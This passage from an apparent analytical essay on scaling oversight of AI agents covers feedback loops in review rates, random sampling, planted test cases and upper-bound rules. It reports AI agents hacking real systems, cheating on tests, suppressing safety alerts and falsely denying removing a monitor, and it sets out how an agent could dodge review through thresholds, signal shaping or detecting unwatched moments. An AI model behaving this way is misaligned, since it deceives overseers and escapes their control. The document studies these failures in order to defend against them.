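A record of good behaviour has some value as evidence. If reviewers have checked 2,000 independent actions and found no harm, they can be 95% confident that the harm rate is below about 0.15%. This assumes that they would have noticed any harm and that future actions will resemble past ones. A new model, new instructions or access to a production database can suddenly make the second assumption false, however long the record is.

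That is a reason to discard credit when the agent changes, as well as over time. CCO could do this by raising λ to at least 1 whenever the company installs a new model, then letting harmless actions bring it down as usual. During the new model's first twenty or so actions, a single harmful one would restore full protection.

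## When does the risk estimate mislead the overseer?

A clean record is evidence only about the actions that someone reviewed. An overseer who lowers scrutiny after finding little harm will find even less the next time, and may then lower scrutiny again.

### How a falling count confirms itself

Suppose the overseer reviews a share of tomorrow's actions in proportion to the harm it catches today. With a harm rate p, a catch rate c and a reviewed share s, reviewers catch pcs harmful actions for every action the agent takes. If k is the constant of proportion, then

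s(t+1) = kpc s(t).

Take the coding agent that does ten harmful things in 1,000 actions a day, with reviewers who catch 80% of the harm they look at. If k is 100, each harmful action caught today buys ten percentage points of review tomorrow, and kpc is 0.8. Starting from full review, the averages are:

| Day | Share reviewed | Harmful actions caught | Harmful actions that get through |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
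| 1 | 100% | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 80% | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 51% | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| 7 | 26% | 2.1 | 7.9 |
| 11 | 11% | 0.9 | 9.1 |

After ten rounds, scrutiny is at 11% of its starting level. The overseer's count has fallen by 89%, but the agent is just as dangerous as before, and more than four times as much harm gets through. Chance makes the decline worse, because if reviewers catch nothing on any one day, the rule sets review to zero, and without review there are no catches to raise it again. There is about a 70% chance that this has happened by day 11.

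If kpc is above 1, the same rule drives review up to 100% on average. With k at 100, the threshold is a harm rate of 1.25%, so review tends towards zero for an agent with a harm rate of 1.2% and towards 100% for an agent at 1.3%.

The incident-based rules in earlier examples avoid this because they count harm that gets past review, which rises when review falls. But they depend on someone noticing the harm. Users will complain about a deleted database whether or not anyone reviewed the command, but a security hole in a patch may go unnoticed for years.

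### Dividing by the share reviewed

The overseer can correct the count of harmful actions caught by dividing it by the share of actions reviewed. On day 11, the overseer catches 0.86 harmful actions while reviewing 10.7% of actions, so the estimate is that full review would catch 8 a day, the same as on day 1. The corrected rule would hold review at 80%. If the overseer knows the catch rate, dividing by that as well gives the true figure of 10 harmful actions a day.

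The corrected estimate is right on average but very noisy when review is light. At 10% review, one catch counts as ten, so the daily estimate jumps between 0, 10 and 20. An estimate with a typical error of about 20% needs roughly 25 catches, which take three days at full review and a month at 10%. With no review, there are no catches to correct, so this method gives no estimate.

A count of zero is especially easy to misread. If reviewers check 100 random actions and find no harm, the highest harm rate p that would produce such a result at least 5% of the time satisfies

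(1 - p)^100 = 0.05,

which gives a p of about 3%. For an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day, the clean sample is therefore compatible with 30 harmful actions a day. That calculation assumes perfect reviewers. With a catch rate of 80% the bound rises to 3.7%, and with the 13.6% that human testers managed in Anthropic's trial, it rises to about 22%. The coding agent in the example, with its ten harmful actions a day, would pass a 100-action check by 80% reviewers about 45% of the time.

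### Patrols that follow past finds

Police forces that send officers wherever they have found crime before face the same problem. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models it with an urn of coloured balls, where each colour stands for a district. Every day the police draw a ball, patrol that district and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

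Suppose a patrol finds crime 10% of the time in district A and 11% of the time in district B. If B gets a share x of the patrols, its share of new balls is

0.11x / (0.11x + 0.10(1 - x)).

This is larger than x whenever both districts get some patrols. At an even split, B gets 52.4% of the new balls. Those balls bring B more patrols, which add more balls for B. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all the patrols. If the two districts have equal crime rates, the split settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls and early luck. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely.

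An overseer who only wants to catch as much harm as possible loses little by putting all the reviews into the slightly riskier class, which is also what ranking by risk would do. But the risk estimate suffers because the other class no longer gets reviewed. Nobody is collecting data in district A any more, so if its crime rate triples, the police will not find out from their patrols.

The remedy is another form of the same correction. If 90% of patrols go to one district, the police should discard 90% of the finds from there before updating the forecast, or weight each find in inverse proportion to the patrol rate. Ensign and colleagues tried this in simulations based on estimated drug use in Oakland, California. The correct split of patrols between two districts was 56.7% to 43.3%. The uncorrected urn sent every patrol to the first district, while the corrected one came close to the right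 split. The correction also worked on PredPol, a commercial forecasting program, without any change to the program, though its forecasts remained noisy.

Residents' crime reports also help, because they arrive whether or not a patrol is there. In the example of the 10% and 11% districts, if reported crimes and those found by patrols count equally, the paper's formula gives B 53.6% of the patrols, close to the correct 52.4%. If reports carry only a tenth of the weight, B gets 62%. For AI agents, user complaints could serve the same purpose. But the formula assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their remedies may fail otherwise.

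### A reactor with good ratings

Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, shows how a good reputation can reduce scrutiny. In March 2002, its operator, FirstEnergy, discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity through more than six inches of steel in the head of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, designed for a different purpose, held back the pressurised coolant. The corrosion had gone on for at least four years, during which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regarded the plant as a good performer.

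That view affected how closely the agency looked at the plant. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (2002), the regional office put its staff where it saw the greatest need. In 1999, inspectors spent 1,422 hours at Davis-Besse, compared with an average of 2,558 at the region's single-reactor sites. In performance review meetings, managers spent much less time on plants with good reputations. In 2001, the agency also cancelled its procedure for inspecting plants' control of boric acid corrosion because inspectors had rarely used it.

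There were many signs of the leak. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2004 that FirstEnergy had to clean boric acid from the plant's air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, though they had seldom needed it in earlier years. Rust particles also turned up in the filters of the radiation monitors. Little of this evidence affected the plant's ratings. Five consecutive inspection reports discussed leakage, but the NRC's summary of plant issues took only two entries from them, both favourable to FirstEnergy. From April 2000 until the discovery, the plant received only green ratings, the best available. One of the rated indicators was the rate of coolant leakage. It could not have revealed the problem alone, because it stayed green until leakage reached half a gallon a minute, and the leak that caused the cavity was probably about 0.025 gallons a minute.

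Light scrutiny is only part of the explanation. Inspector posts were vacant, and long shutdowns at three other sites in the region took up staff. Inspectors also knew about the rust and the acid but had not been trained to understand what these might mean. In the formula, c was low as well as s, so extra hours from the same inspectors might have achieved little. The GAO doubted that filling the vacancies would have been enough.

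By contrast, after cracks appeared in parts of this kind, France had required an extensive inspection with the insulation removed at every refuelling, regardless of the plant's reputation.

### Quiet periods and bursts

In the examples so far, the estimate went wrong because too few people were looking. An estimate can also go wrong under full review if nothing happens that would test it. The same problem occurs in adaptive control, where a controller estimates a system's properties while running it.

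An adaptive cruise control, for example, might estimate how strongly the car responds to the throttle. On a level road at a steady speed, the throttle hardly moves, so the measurements contain almost no information about the response, and small errors can make the estimate badly wrong. At the next hill, the controller acts on that estimate and the car's speed swings. The swings provide the missing information, so the estimate improves and the speed steadies, but the cycle repeats after the next long level stretch. Engineers call this bursting. *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (Anderson, 1985) analyses it for several widely used algorithms and suggests using more varied input signals to prevent it. *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) counts bursting among the failures that engineers had to explain and remedy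 before people could have confidence in adaptive control.

Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, gives a simple account of the mechanism. Suppose the measured output is

y = wθ + d,

where w is the input, θ is the unknown property and d is a small disturbance. When w is zero, y contains no information about θ. If θ drifts meanwhile, the estimator is "blind" to the change, and the error appears all at once when w returns.

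For an overseer, w could be the number of risky tasks an agent does in a day and θ the harm per risky task. Suppose the overseer correctly estimates θ at 0.01. The agent then does only routine edits for two months, during which a model update raises θ to 0.2. With no risky tasks to do, the agent causes no harm, so the overseer's daily forecast of zero harm stays correct. When the company then gives the agent 100 database changes, the overseer expects one harmful action, but the agent takes 20.

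A little risky work may not be enough to prevent this. Suppose the agent does one risky task a day and causes 0.2 harmful actions a day on average. If reviewers miss 0.19 of those, the record fits a θ of 0.01 perfectly. That daily error is trivial, but when 100 risky tasks arrive, the forecast is too low by about 19 harmful actions.

Tsakalis proves that, for a broad class of estimators, the size of the worst burst depends on how widely θ could vary and how large w can get, and does not shrink to zero as the disturbance does. Ignoring errors below a threshold, a common remedy, helps when θ is constant but gives no such protection when θ drifts. Tsakalis constructed the inputs to mislead the estimator, so these results show what can still happen after a quiet record, not what usually happens.

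### Tests that were connected to the internet

A risk estimate based on context can fail without any history if the context is mislabelled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The instructions for each exercise described a simulation with no internet access. An outside partner had built the exercises, and a configuration mistake left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic's released models have. The scheduling signal was the false label "simulation", which led to the lenient setting.

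In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic's beliefs about which tests allowed internet access also limited its first search for incidents. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, but missed a set in which a model also had access. Staff found the fourth incident in that set while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many it had no particular reason to suspect, and found no other incidents as severe.

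A false label can also mislead a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning. Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitors that block actions live caught the behaviour reliably, but one that reviews reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because the model had argued persuasively that its surroundings were simulated. An overseer should therefore get facts about the context from a source other than the agent. For example, a program could try to reach an outside address before every supposedly isolated test and switch the safeguards on if it succeeds.

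A correct label might not have prevented everything. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), treated the incidents mainly as operational failures. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way about evidence that the internet was real. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that it was real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, again without cyber safeguards, and the model still took unauthorised actions. The mistake in that case was the lenient setting, since the label was correct.

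### A good record from working alone

An agent's record can mislead if the agent's circumstances have changed, even when the record is accurate, recent and based on full review. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty and honest code could not pass it. An agent could report the fault, submit code that failed, or cheat, against instructions, by writing code to fool the test.

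Agents based on one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared file of everyone's earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

An overseer that relied on the agents' record from working alone would underestimate their cheating rate by a factor of thirteen, and averaging in new evidence would correct the estimate slowly. For example, if the overseer averaged the cheating rate over the last 1,000 tasks, its estimate would rise only from 7% to 11% after 50 tasks at the higher rate.

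The overseer's own mistakes can start this. When a check passes a cheat, it puts an accepted example where other agents can read it, so a missed cheat raises p later. Catching the cheat gives only limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw the cheats in the file still cheated, even though nearly all of those cheats were marked as rejected. Removing a bad example from shared files may therefore matter as much as rejecting it. Warnings from honest agents also helped. With one cheater in the team and no acceptance marks, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

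The size of the effect depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every problem contained a test that only cheating could pass, so the temptation was stronger and more constant than in ordinary work. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but on the second all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The 94% figure is not a forecast for deployed agents, but it does show that the same model, under the same prohibition, can have very different harm rates depending on what it has just read. An overseer should therefore treat access to other agents' work as a change of context.

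### Random samples at every level

Most of these failures have a common remedy, which is to collect some data that the risk estimate did not select. The simplest way is to review a random sample of every type of action, including the ones the overseer considers safe. (Random checks can also deter deliberate violations, but here their purpose is measurement.)

In the first coding agent example, reviewers checked all 100 deletions a day and none of the 900 edits, two of which were harmful. When six of the harmful deletions a day became edits, the overseer had no way to notice. If it reviews 50 random edits a day and catches 80% of the harmful ones it sees, it can expect 2.7 catches in 30 days when two edits a day are harmful, and 10.7 when eight are. Raising the alarm at seven catches gives it about a 91% chance of noticing the change within the month and only a 2% chance of a false alarm.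 This increases the amount of review by half. At the higher rate, about 230 harmful edits still get through during that month, so a sample of this size can correct the estimate but does little to stop the harm.

The sample should include actions that the system blocked. Without them, the overseer learns only how often its lenient setting is too lenient, and can't tell how often its strict setting blocks actions needlessly.

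A small sample is worth reviewing carefully, because the correction for s cannot make up for harm that the reviewers fail to recognise. The overseer can estimate how much they miss by having two reviewers check the same sample independently. If the first finds 20 harmful actions and the second finds 15, including 12 of the first one's 20, then the second reviewer caught 60% of what the first one found. If that rate applies to all the harm in the sample, the sample contains 15 / 0.6 = 25 harmful actions.

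The method underestimates the number of dangerous commands when both reviewers miss the same ones. Anthropic's trial provides a check because all 1,053 planted commands were dangerous. The testers rejected 143 commands, the classifier blocked 937, and both caught 137. The formula gives 143 × 937 / 137 = 978 dangerous commands, which is 7% too low. That error is small for this purpose, but these commands were flagrantly dangerous. Two reviewers might miss many more of the same commands when the danger is subtle.

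### Planted test cases

The overseer can measure the catch rate more directly by planting harmful-looking cases whose correct verdict it already knows. Weber and Taneja recommend this to check whether human reviewers are still attentive, and it works on automatic reviewers too. It also addresses Anderson's problem, because planted cases keep testing the overseer's response when ordinary work does not.

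Planted cases help estimate c but not p, so they complement random samples. With 100 planted cases and a catch rate around 80%, the margin of error is about eight percentage points. If reviewers catch 30 out of 30, the overseer can be 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of cases like those.

Planted cases give a misleading catch rate when they are easier to spot than real harmful actions. Suppose reviewers who check everything catch eight harmful actions a day. If they catch 89% of planted cases, the overseer will estimate that there are nine harmful actions a day. But if the real ones are as ambiguous as those in AmPermBench, where auto mode's classifier stopped about 30%, and the reviewers catch the same share, there are nearly 27. The planted cases should therefore be as hard to spot as the harm the overseer is worried about, and the designers need to keep adding new kinds.

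Anthropic's replay of the three incidents is close to a planted test. It exposed the weakness of the monitor that reads reasoning, which ordinary transcripts might not have revealed. But a replay can include only incidents that someone has already found. Anthropic says its pre-release testing had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added one.

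The overseer should leave planted test cases out of its count of real harm. It should make sure they cannot do damage, as Anthropic did by changing only the text of the prompt. Vaid's results suggest also keeping planted cheats out of any file that working agents can read.

### Acting on the upper bound

Samples and tests leave the overseer uncertain about the harm rate. A cautious rule bases scrutiny on the highest rate that the evidence leaves plausible, so that greater uncertainty leads to more review.

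If reviewers have found no harmful actions in n random reviews, the upper bound on the rate of harm at 95% confidence is about 3/n. Suppose k is again 100, so the overseer reviews a share of actions equal to 100 times this bound. That share is 100% after 300 clean reviews, 50% after 600, and 10% after 3,000. As the share falls, new evidence arrives more slowly, so the share also falls more slowly. With 1,000 actions a day and an agent that never does harm, the share takes about a month to fall to 7%.

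If the overseer counts only the last 30 days, because older evidence may no longer apply, review dips to about 7%, then rises as the heavy early reviews drop out of the count, and settles at 10%. That is 100 reviews a day, or 3,000 in the window, which give a bound of 0.1% and so a review share of 10%. The need for fresh evidence keeps review from fading away, so the designer doesn't have to choose a minimum. For the agent that does ten harmful things a day, the same rule settles at about 89% review, compared with 80% under the corrected estimate alone, because it adds about 90 reviews a day to allow for uncertainty.

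An overseer that recalculates the 95% bound every day and relaxes scrutiny at the first low result has many chances to get one by luck, so its real confidence is below 95%. Some statistical bounds stay valid however often the overseer checks them, but they need somewhat more data.

The NRC's handling of Davis-Besse in late 2001 shows what happens without such a rule. The agency had drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of December for an inspection, but let it run until mid-February, partly because of an estimate that the risk was low. The GAO found that the NRC had not analysed the uncertainty in this estimate, and the GAO's consultants believed that such an analysis would have shown the estimate to be of questionable value. The NRC also wanted direct proof of a leak before ordering a shutdown, but it could get that proof only by shutting the plant down, which the GAO called a "Catch-22".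 All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracks and leaks. Under an upper-bound rule, the missing inspection would have counted in favour of a shutdown.

Besides calculating a bound, the overseer has to commit in advance to acting on the result. A bound alone would not have been enough here, since even the NRC's own estimate was above the level of risk it generally accepts. The NRC objected to the GAO's account of how it had used risk estimates. A statistical bound also covers only chance variation in the sample, so it would not have protected against the false "simulation" label or the change in Vaid's agents when they joined a team.

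### Evidence that would justify relaxing

Before lowering scrutiny for one type of action, an overseer should show that the harm rate is low in a random sample of that type, and should measure the reviewers' catch rate on difficult planted cases. To show that fewer than one action in 1,000 is harmful, reviewers who catch 80% of harmful actions would have to find none in about 3,750 random reviews. If they find one, they need about 5,900 reviews in all. The sample should come from the current model, with its current tools and current access to other agents' work. A technical check should confirm any label that the scrutiny rule relies on.

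To test its risk estimate, the overseer could write down how many harmful actions it expects in the next random sample before a new model or a new kind of task arrives, then compare that number with the number found. An estimate that has passed several such tests, including some after changes, deserves more trust than one that has only matched a long quiet period. The overseer could also test its ranking by checking whether the types of action it calls safe involve less harm than the others.

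None of this shows how the agent will behave under less scrutiny, and p may depend on s. To find out, a company could relax scrutiny in a random half of its deployments, then have careful reviewers examine equal random samples from both halves. If the reviewers made no errors, the company would need about 2,300 reviews in each half for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the harm rate from 1% to 2%, and about 23,500 in each half for the same chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%.

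For rarer harms, reviewers cannot gather enough evidence. To show that an agent deletes a production database less than once in a million actions, they would need to check three million actions without finding a deletion. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would need more than eight years to produce that many, and no model will stay in service unchanged for that long. A clean record therefore cannot justify relaxing protection against harm of this kind, and the company would do better to deny the agent access to the deletion command.

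## Can the agent influence or detect the scrutiny level?

A random sample gives a fair picture of an agent only if the agent acts the same way whether or not someone will check. Suppose the coding agent does ten harmful things among its 1,000 daily actions, and the overseer reviews 100 actions at random and recognises any harm among them. On average, one of the ten lands in the sample, which gives a correct estimate of ten a day. Now suppose the agent gets a hint before each action about whether a review is coming, and does harm only when the hint says no. If the hint is right with probability a and the overseer reviews a share s, the share of harmful actions that land in the sample is

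s(1 - a) / (s(1 - a) + (1 - s)a).

This share is 2.7% when s is 0.1 and a is 0.8. The overseer finds a harmful action about once every four days and estimates the total at under three a day. The hint also weakens a floor meant to deter violations. An 11% floor deters about as much as a 3% floor would without the hint, and the overseer would have to review about a third of all actions to restore the 11% chance of review. If a is 0.5, the hint carries no information and the share is simply s.

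A model that has learned to take more care whenever a prompt mentions review would produce this pattern even without a plan.

### What the agent or attacker has to know

An agent or attacker can exploit lenient oversight by influencing the signal that sets the scrutiny level, by staying just below a threshold for closer scrutiny, or by acting differently when scrutiny seems low.

Shaping the signal means changing the measurement that sets the scrutiny level, for example by building up a good record or making a dangerous request look routine. To do this on purpose, an agent must know what the overseer measures and which values look safe, but it doesn't need to know the exact threshold or whether anyone is watching at the moment. It can also happen by accident, as when an agent that cannot delete a file empties it instead.

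An agent can avoid review by keeping each action below the threshold, even if the measurement of each action is accurate. If payments above $1,000 go to a person, eleven payments of $910 move $10,010 without review. The agent must know the threshold fairly precisely or be able to make enough low-stakes attempts to find it by trial.

An agent can act differently when scrutiny seems low without knowing the rule that sets the scrutiny level. It needs only a cue about the current setting, such as a missing prompt, a shorter pause before a command runs, or an environment that looks like a test.

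### Air pollution on unmonitored days

Air pollution monitoring in the United States shows what can happen when the schedule of checks is public. Counties have to keep particle pollution below a national limit, but many monitoring sites take a sample only one day in six, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the dates a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) compared monitored and unmonitored days using 13 years of satellite data on how much sunlight airborne particles block. By this measure, particle pollution around these sites was 1.6% lower on monitored days, a difference about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends.

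Little else in the economy or the weather runs on a six-day cycle, so a reaction to the sampling schedule is the most plausible cause of the gap. The gap also disappeared when a site's monitor was retired, and sites that sampled every day had no gap, which supports this explanation.

The gap was larger than average, at over 7%, when a county's recent pollution had come close to the legal limit, and almost zero after a spell of clean air. The samples were therefore most misleading when the county's legal status was in doubt. Local governments may have helped to coordinate the cuts. Across 346 cities and metropolitan areas, public warnings that ask people to pollute less were 10% more likely on monitored days. Zou found that pollution fell on monitored days rather than moving to other days, so the schedule mainly concealed harm and did not add to it.

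The EPA used a fixed cycle because a random one would have cost more to administer. Sampling every day would have cost about $41,000 a site each year, compared with $21,000 for one day in six. A software overseer can generate random numbers with very little computation, so there is less reason to put it on a predictable schedule.

Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised official emissions tests without needing to know when they were scheduled, and ran the pollution controls fully only during those tests. More tests of the same kind would not have exposed this. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. The case is strong evidence that a standard test is easy to detect, but weaker evidence about AI agents, because Volkswagen's engineers wrote the rule on purpose. Whether a language model would learn such a rule from training is an open question.

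Those under scrutiny may also control the measuring equipment. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether local governments' pollution monitors tended to shut down when those governments were forecasting bad air. They tested more than 1,300 monitors and found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas. That many tests would produce about 65 false positives at the usual 5% level, so they used statistical methods designed for large numbers of tests. A heatwave can both raise pollution and break equipment, so the timing can't show why a particular monitor stopped.

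### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour, so OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses two measures. "Verbalized metagaming" is written reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored, and "oversight gaming" is acting on such reasoning in a way that undermines the oversight.

Reasoning about monitoring can accompany good behaviour. OpenAI gives the example of a model that decides to follow the user's instructions because a monitor might catch a violation. An overseer would call that successful deterrence, but that reasoning gives the model no grounds to obey once it believes the monitor is off. OpenAI considers such reasoning harmless in itself but necessary for deliberately evading oversight.

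OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These results don't show that the model behaves worse when it thinks nobody is watching. OpenAI said the evasion findings for GPT-6 Astra came largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade the monitor. Such tests measure whether a model can evade a monitor, not whether it is inclined to. In OpenAI's alignment tests, GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions.

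A model might do well on alignment tests because it recognises them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects tests to become more misleading over time and concludes that OpenAI is losing ground when a new model merely matches the old one's scores. That is a good reason to trust the scores less, but how much less depends on how much recognition changes behaviour. Counting a model's test-related remarks does not measure that effect, and it also misses anything the model recognises without writing it down.

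Recognizing a test has no predictable effect on how careful a model is. The model may take more care because someone is grading it, or less because nothing seems real. The second may have happened in Anthropic's hacking exercises, although the false "simulation" label explains only part of what the models did there.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

*OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) describes two cases from October 2026 in which an OpenAI agent weakened the company's safety monitoring. Both agents acted on what they knew about oversight, but their motives are unclear.

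In one case, a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to collect employee feedback from Slack without posting anything there. When the safety monitor stalled, the agent first decided that the ban on messages did not cover automatic safety alerts. A helper agent agreed and warned against silencing them. The first agent then changed its mind and had the alerts suppressed. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no person received them, and the agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

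In the other case, a user asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to copy a component from reference code. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. When it passed the work to a helper, it softened this instruction to monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference code, and it and the helper then both took that as permission to leave the monitor out. The user later asked the agent whether it had removed the monitor, and it said no.

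According to ABC News, OpenAI thinks this could be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pushes too hard to complete its task. That explanation partly fits the details, since both agents were doing ordinary engineering work and each had an instruction that it could stretch to cover what it did. But the agent in the Slack case had reached the correct reading before abandoning it. The other agent had received an explicit prohibition, and its false denial is hard to attribute to zeal for the task. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI has not determined whether the cause was overzealous instruction-following or a tendency to evade monitoring.

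The agent's motive for weakening monitoring hardly matters for blocking the next attempt, but it matters a good deal for predicting how often attempts will happen. An overzealous agent will probably weaken monitoring only when it gets in the way of an instruction, while an agent inclined to evade monitoring might weaken it in any task that offers the chance.

OpenAI plans to run paired evaluations, rerun the agents from the same point to see how often they make the same choice, and examine the models' internal activity. One useful pair would be two versions of a task, one with the safety monitor and the other with a harmless usage counter in the same place. If agents removed both equally often, we would not need to assume a particular aversion to monitoring to explain their behavior.

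While the two cases were happening, neither got OpenAI's highest severity rating, the only one that alerts the security team immediately, and OpenAI's systems did not automatically stop either run. OpenAI also found several cases in which a monitored agent launched other software with monitoring turned off.

### A defence that extends trust during a task

An attacker may not need to tamper with the monitoring if they can persuade the overseer to trust the wrong information. Agents often have to act on information they find during a task, such as a verification code in an email, and an overseer that trusts only the user's original request will block these actions. But if the overseer trusts whatever the agent finds, attackers can get instructions past it by planting them in web pages and messages.

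*ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) proposes a compromise. At the start of a task, the system trusts only the user's request. Whenever the agent retrieves something, a small model divides it into segments and admits only those the task needs. The system uses everything admitted so far to judge the next retrieval, so the trusted content grows as the task proceeds.

They tested ATrust on AgentDyn, which has 60 long tasks and 560 planted attacks, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent.

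| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| No defence | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| ATrust, trusting only the original request throughout | 14.0% | 42.6% |
| ATrust | 3.6% | 46.2% |
| ATrust, facing automatically optimised attacks | 8.3% | 38.9% |
| ATrust, facing attacks on its trust mechanism | 12.1% | 38.4% |

Extending trust made the system safer against ordinary attacks, presumably because a planted instruction stands out more when the system has information about what the task involves. But attacks aimed at the trust mechanism succeeded more than three times as often as ordinary ones. If attempts were independent, ten attacks on the trust mechanism would have a 72% chance of at least one success, compared with 31% for ten ordinary attacks.

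The targeted attack was also simple and written by hand, so a persistent attacker might do better. It is unclear whether extending trust would still be an advantage then, because the 14.0% for the fixed version comes only from ordinary attacks. One mistake could also lead to others, because the system uses anything it wrongly admits as evidence when judging what comes next.

The 50.2% probably overstates the danger to current agents, because GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model. When the agent used the newer Kimi-K2.5 with no defence, 11.7% of attacks succeeded. The success rate also depends heavily on which model decides what to admit. When Zhang and Lu replaced their specially trained model with the much larger Qwen3-Coder, the success rate for ordinary attacks on the GPT-4o-mini agent rose from 3.6% to 35.1%.

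Never extending trust can be just as impractical. CaMeL, a stricter defence in the same comparison, let no attacks through but completed none of the tasks.

### Choosing signals that are hard to change

The overseer can make shaping harder by setting scrutiny according to facts that the agent and outside attackers cannot easily change.

| Signal | Who can change it | How the overseer can check it |
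|---|---|---|
| The agent's stated purpose | The agent, or anyone whose text it reads | Ask the user |
| Type of command | The agent, by using a different command | Run it in an isolated copy and look at the effects |
| The agent's record | The agent, by behaving well for a while | Review random samples |
| A label such as "test" | Whoever set up the environment | Test the environment from outside |
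| Destination of data | The agent, by sending it elsewhere | Read the address as the data leaves |
| Whether the action can be undone | Anyone who can delete the backups | Try restoring from a backup |
| The agent's permissions | Administrators | Look them up in the access system |

Where data is sent is a good signal of risk even though the agent chooses the destination, because an agent that avoids review by sending data to an approved address has also avoided the leak. The type of command is not a good signal in this way, because an agent could avoid review by emptying a file instead of deleting it and still do the same damage.

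In the earlier example, switching from deletions to edits raised the number of harmful actions that got through from 3.6 to 8.4 a day. If the overseer reviewed every action that would destroy data, whatever the command, switching would make no difference and the number would stay at about 3.6. This assumes that the overseer can tell when an edit would destroy data and has time to review all the edits that would.

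Hard facts about an action, such as its reversibility, destination and required permissions, can't settle every case. Cancelling your own job and cancelling a colleague's may match on all three, so the overseer still needs softer evidence, such as the conversation, to tell them apart. One safe way to use that evidence is to let it raise scrutiny but never lower it below the level the hard facts require. An agent would then gain nothing by arguing persuasively. An attacker could still waste reviewers' time by making harmless work look suspicious, so the overseer would need to limit how many extra reviews soft evidence can trigger.

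### Hiding the current setting

Keeping the scrutiny level secret works only as long as the agent cannot infer it, and an agent that can see when its actions are reviewed can infer it quickly. Suppose the overseer reviews 50% of actions under the strict setting and 5% under the lenient one, and the agent initially considers the two settings equally likely. An action is 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9 times as likely to go unreviewed under the lenient setting. If the agent's first five actions all go unreviewed, the odds are about 25 to 1 that the setting is lenient.

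The overseer could hide which actions it reviews by delaying every action equally. If a review takes ten seconds and the agent takes 1,000 actions a day, this adds nearly three hours of waiting a day, compared with 17 minutes if only the 100 reviewed actions were delayed. Most of the extra waiting would fall on honest users.

Timing the reviews differently avoids most of this drawback. If the overseer can undo an action, it can let the action run before drawing the random sample. The agent then can't detect in advance whether the action will be reviewed, and nobody has to wait for a review. The overseer can review all irreversible actions in advance, so there is no lenient setting to detect. However, reviewing them all may take more time than the reviewers have, and an agent that keeps a memory between sessions could still learn about the sample from its consequences.

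Secret rules also make work harder for honest users. A developer who doesn't know why the overseer blocked a command can't correct it and may try several variations, which looks like an attacker searching for a gap. OpenAI tells developers which kinds of request its misalignment monitoring covers and warns that the monitoring can miss problems or flag legitimate activity. Honest developers can use this information to decide where to add their own safeguards, but anyone else can use it to see where coverage is thinner.

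A better compromise is usually to publish the rule and the review rate but keep the random draw secret. Users then know that the overseer will check 5% of their edits, and they can dispute a decision, but nobody knows which edits it will check. Keeping the rule secret may achieve little anyway, as with airport profiling.

### Adding up small signals

If each piece of the harm looks innocent on its own, random review does little against an agent that stays below a threshold. OpenAI found that a long-running model could take steps that each looked acceptable but together led to an outcome the company would not have approved. The company paused internal deployment and rebuilt the model's safeguards, partly to monitor whole sequences of actions.

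A standard way to add up weak evidence is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

total(t+1) = max(0, total(t) + score - k).

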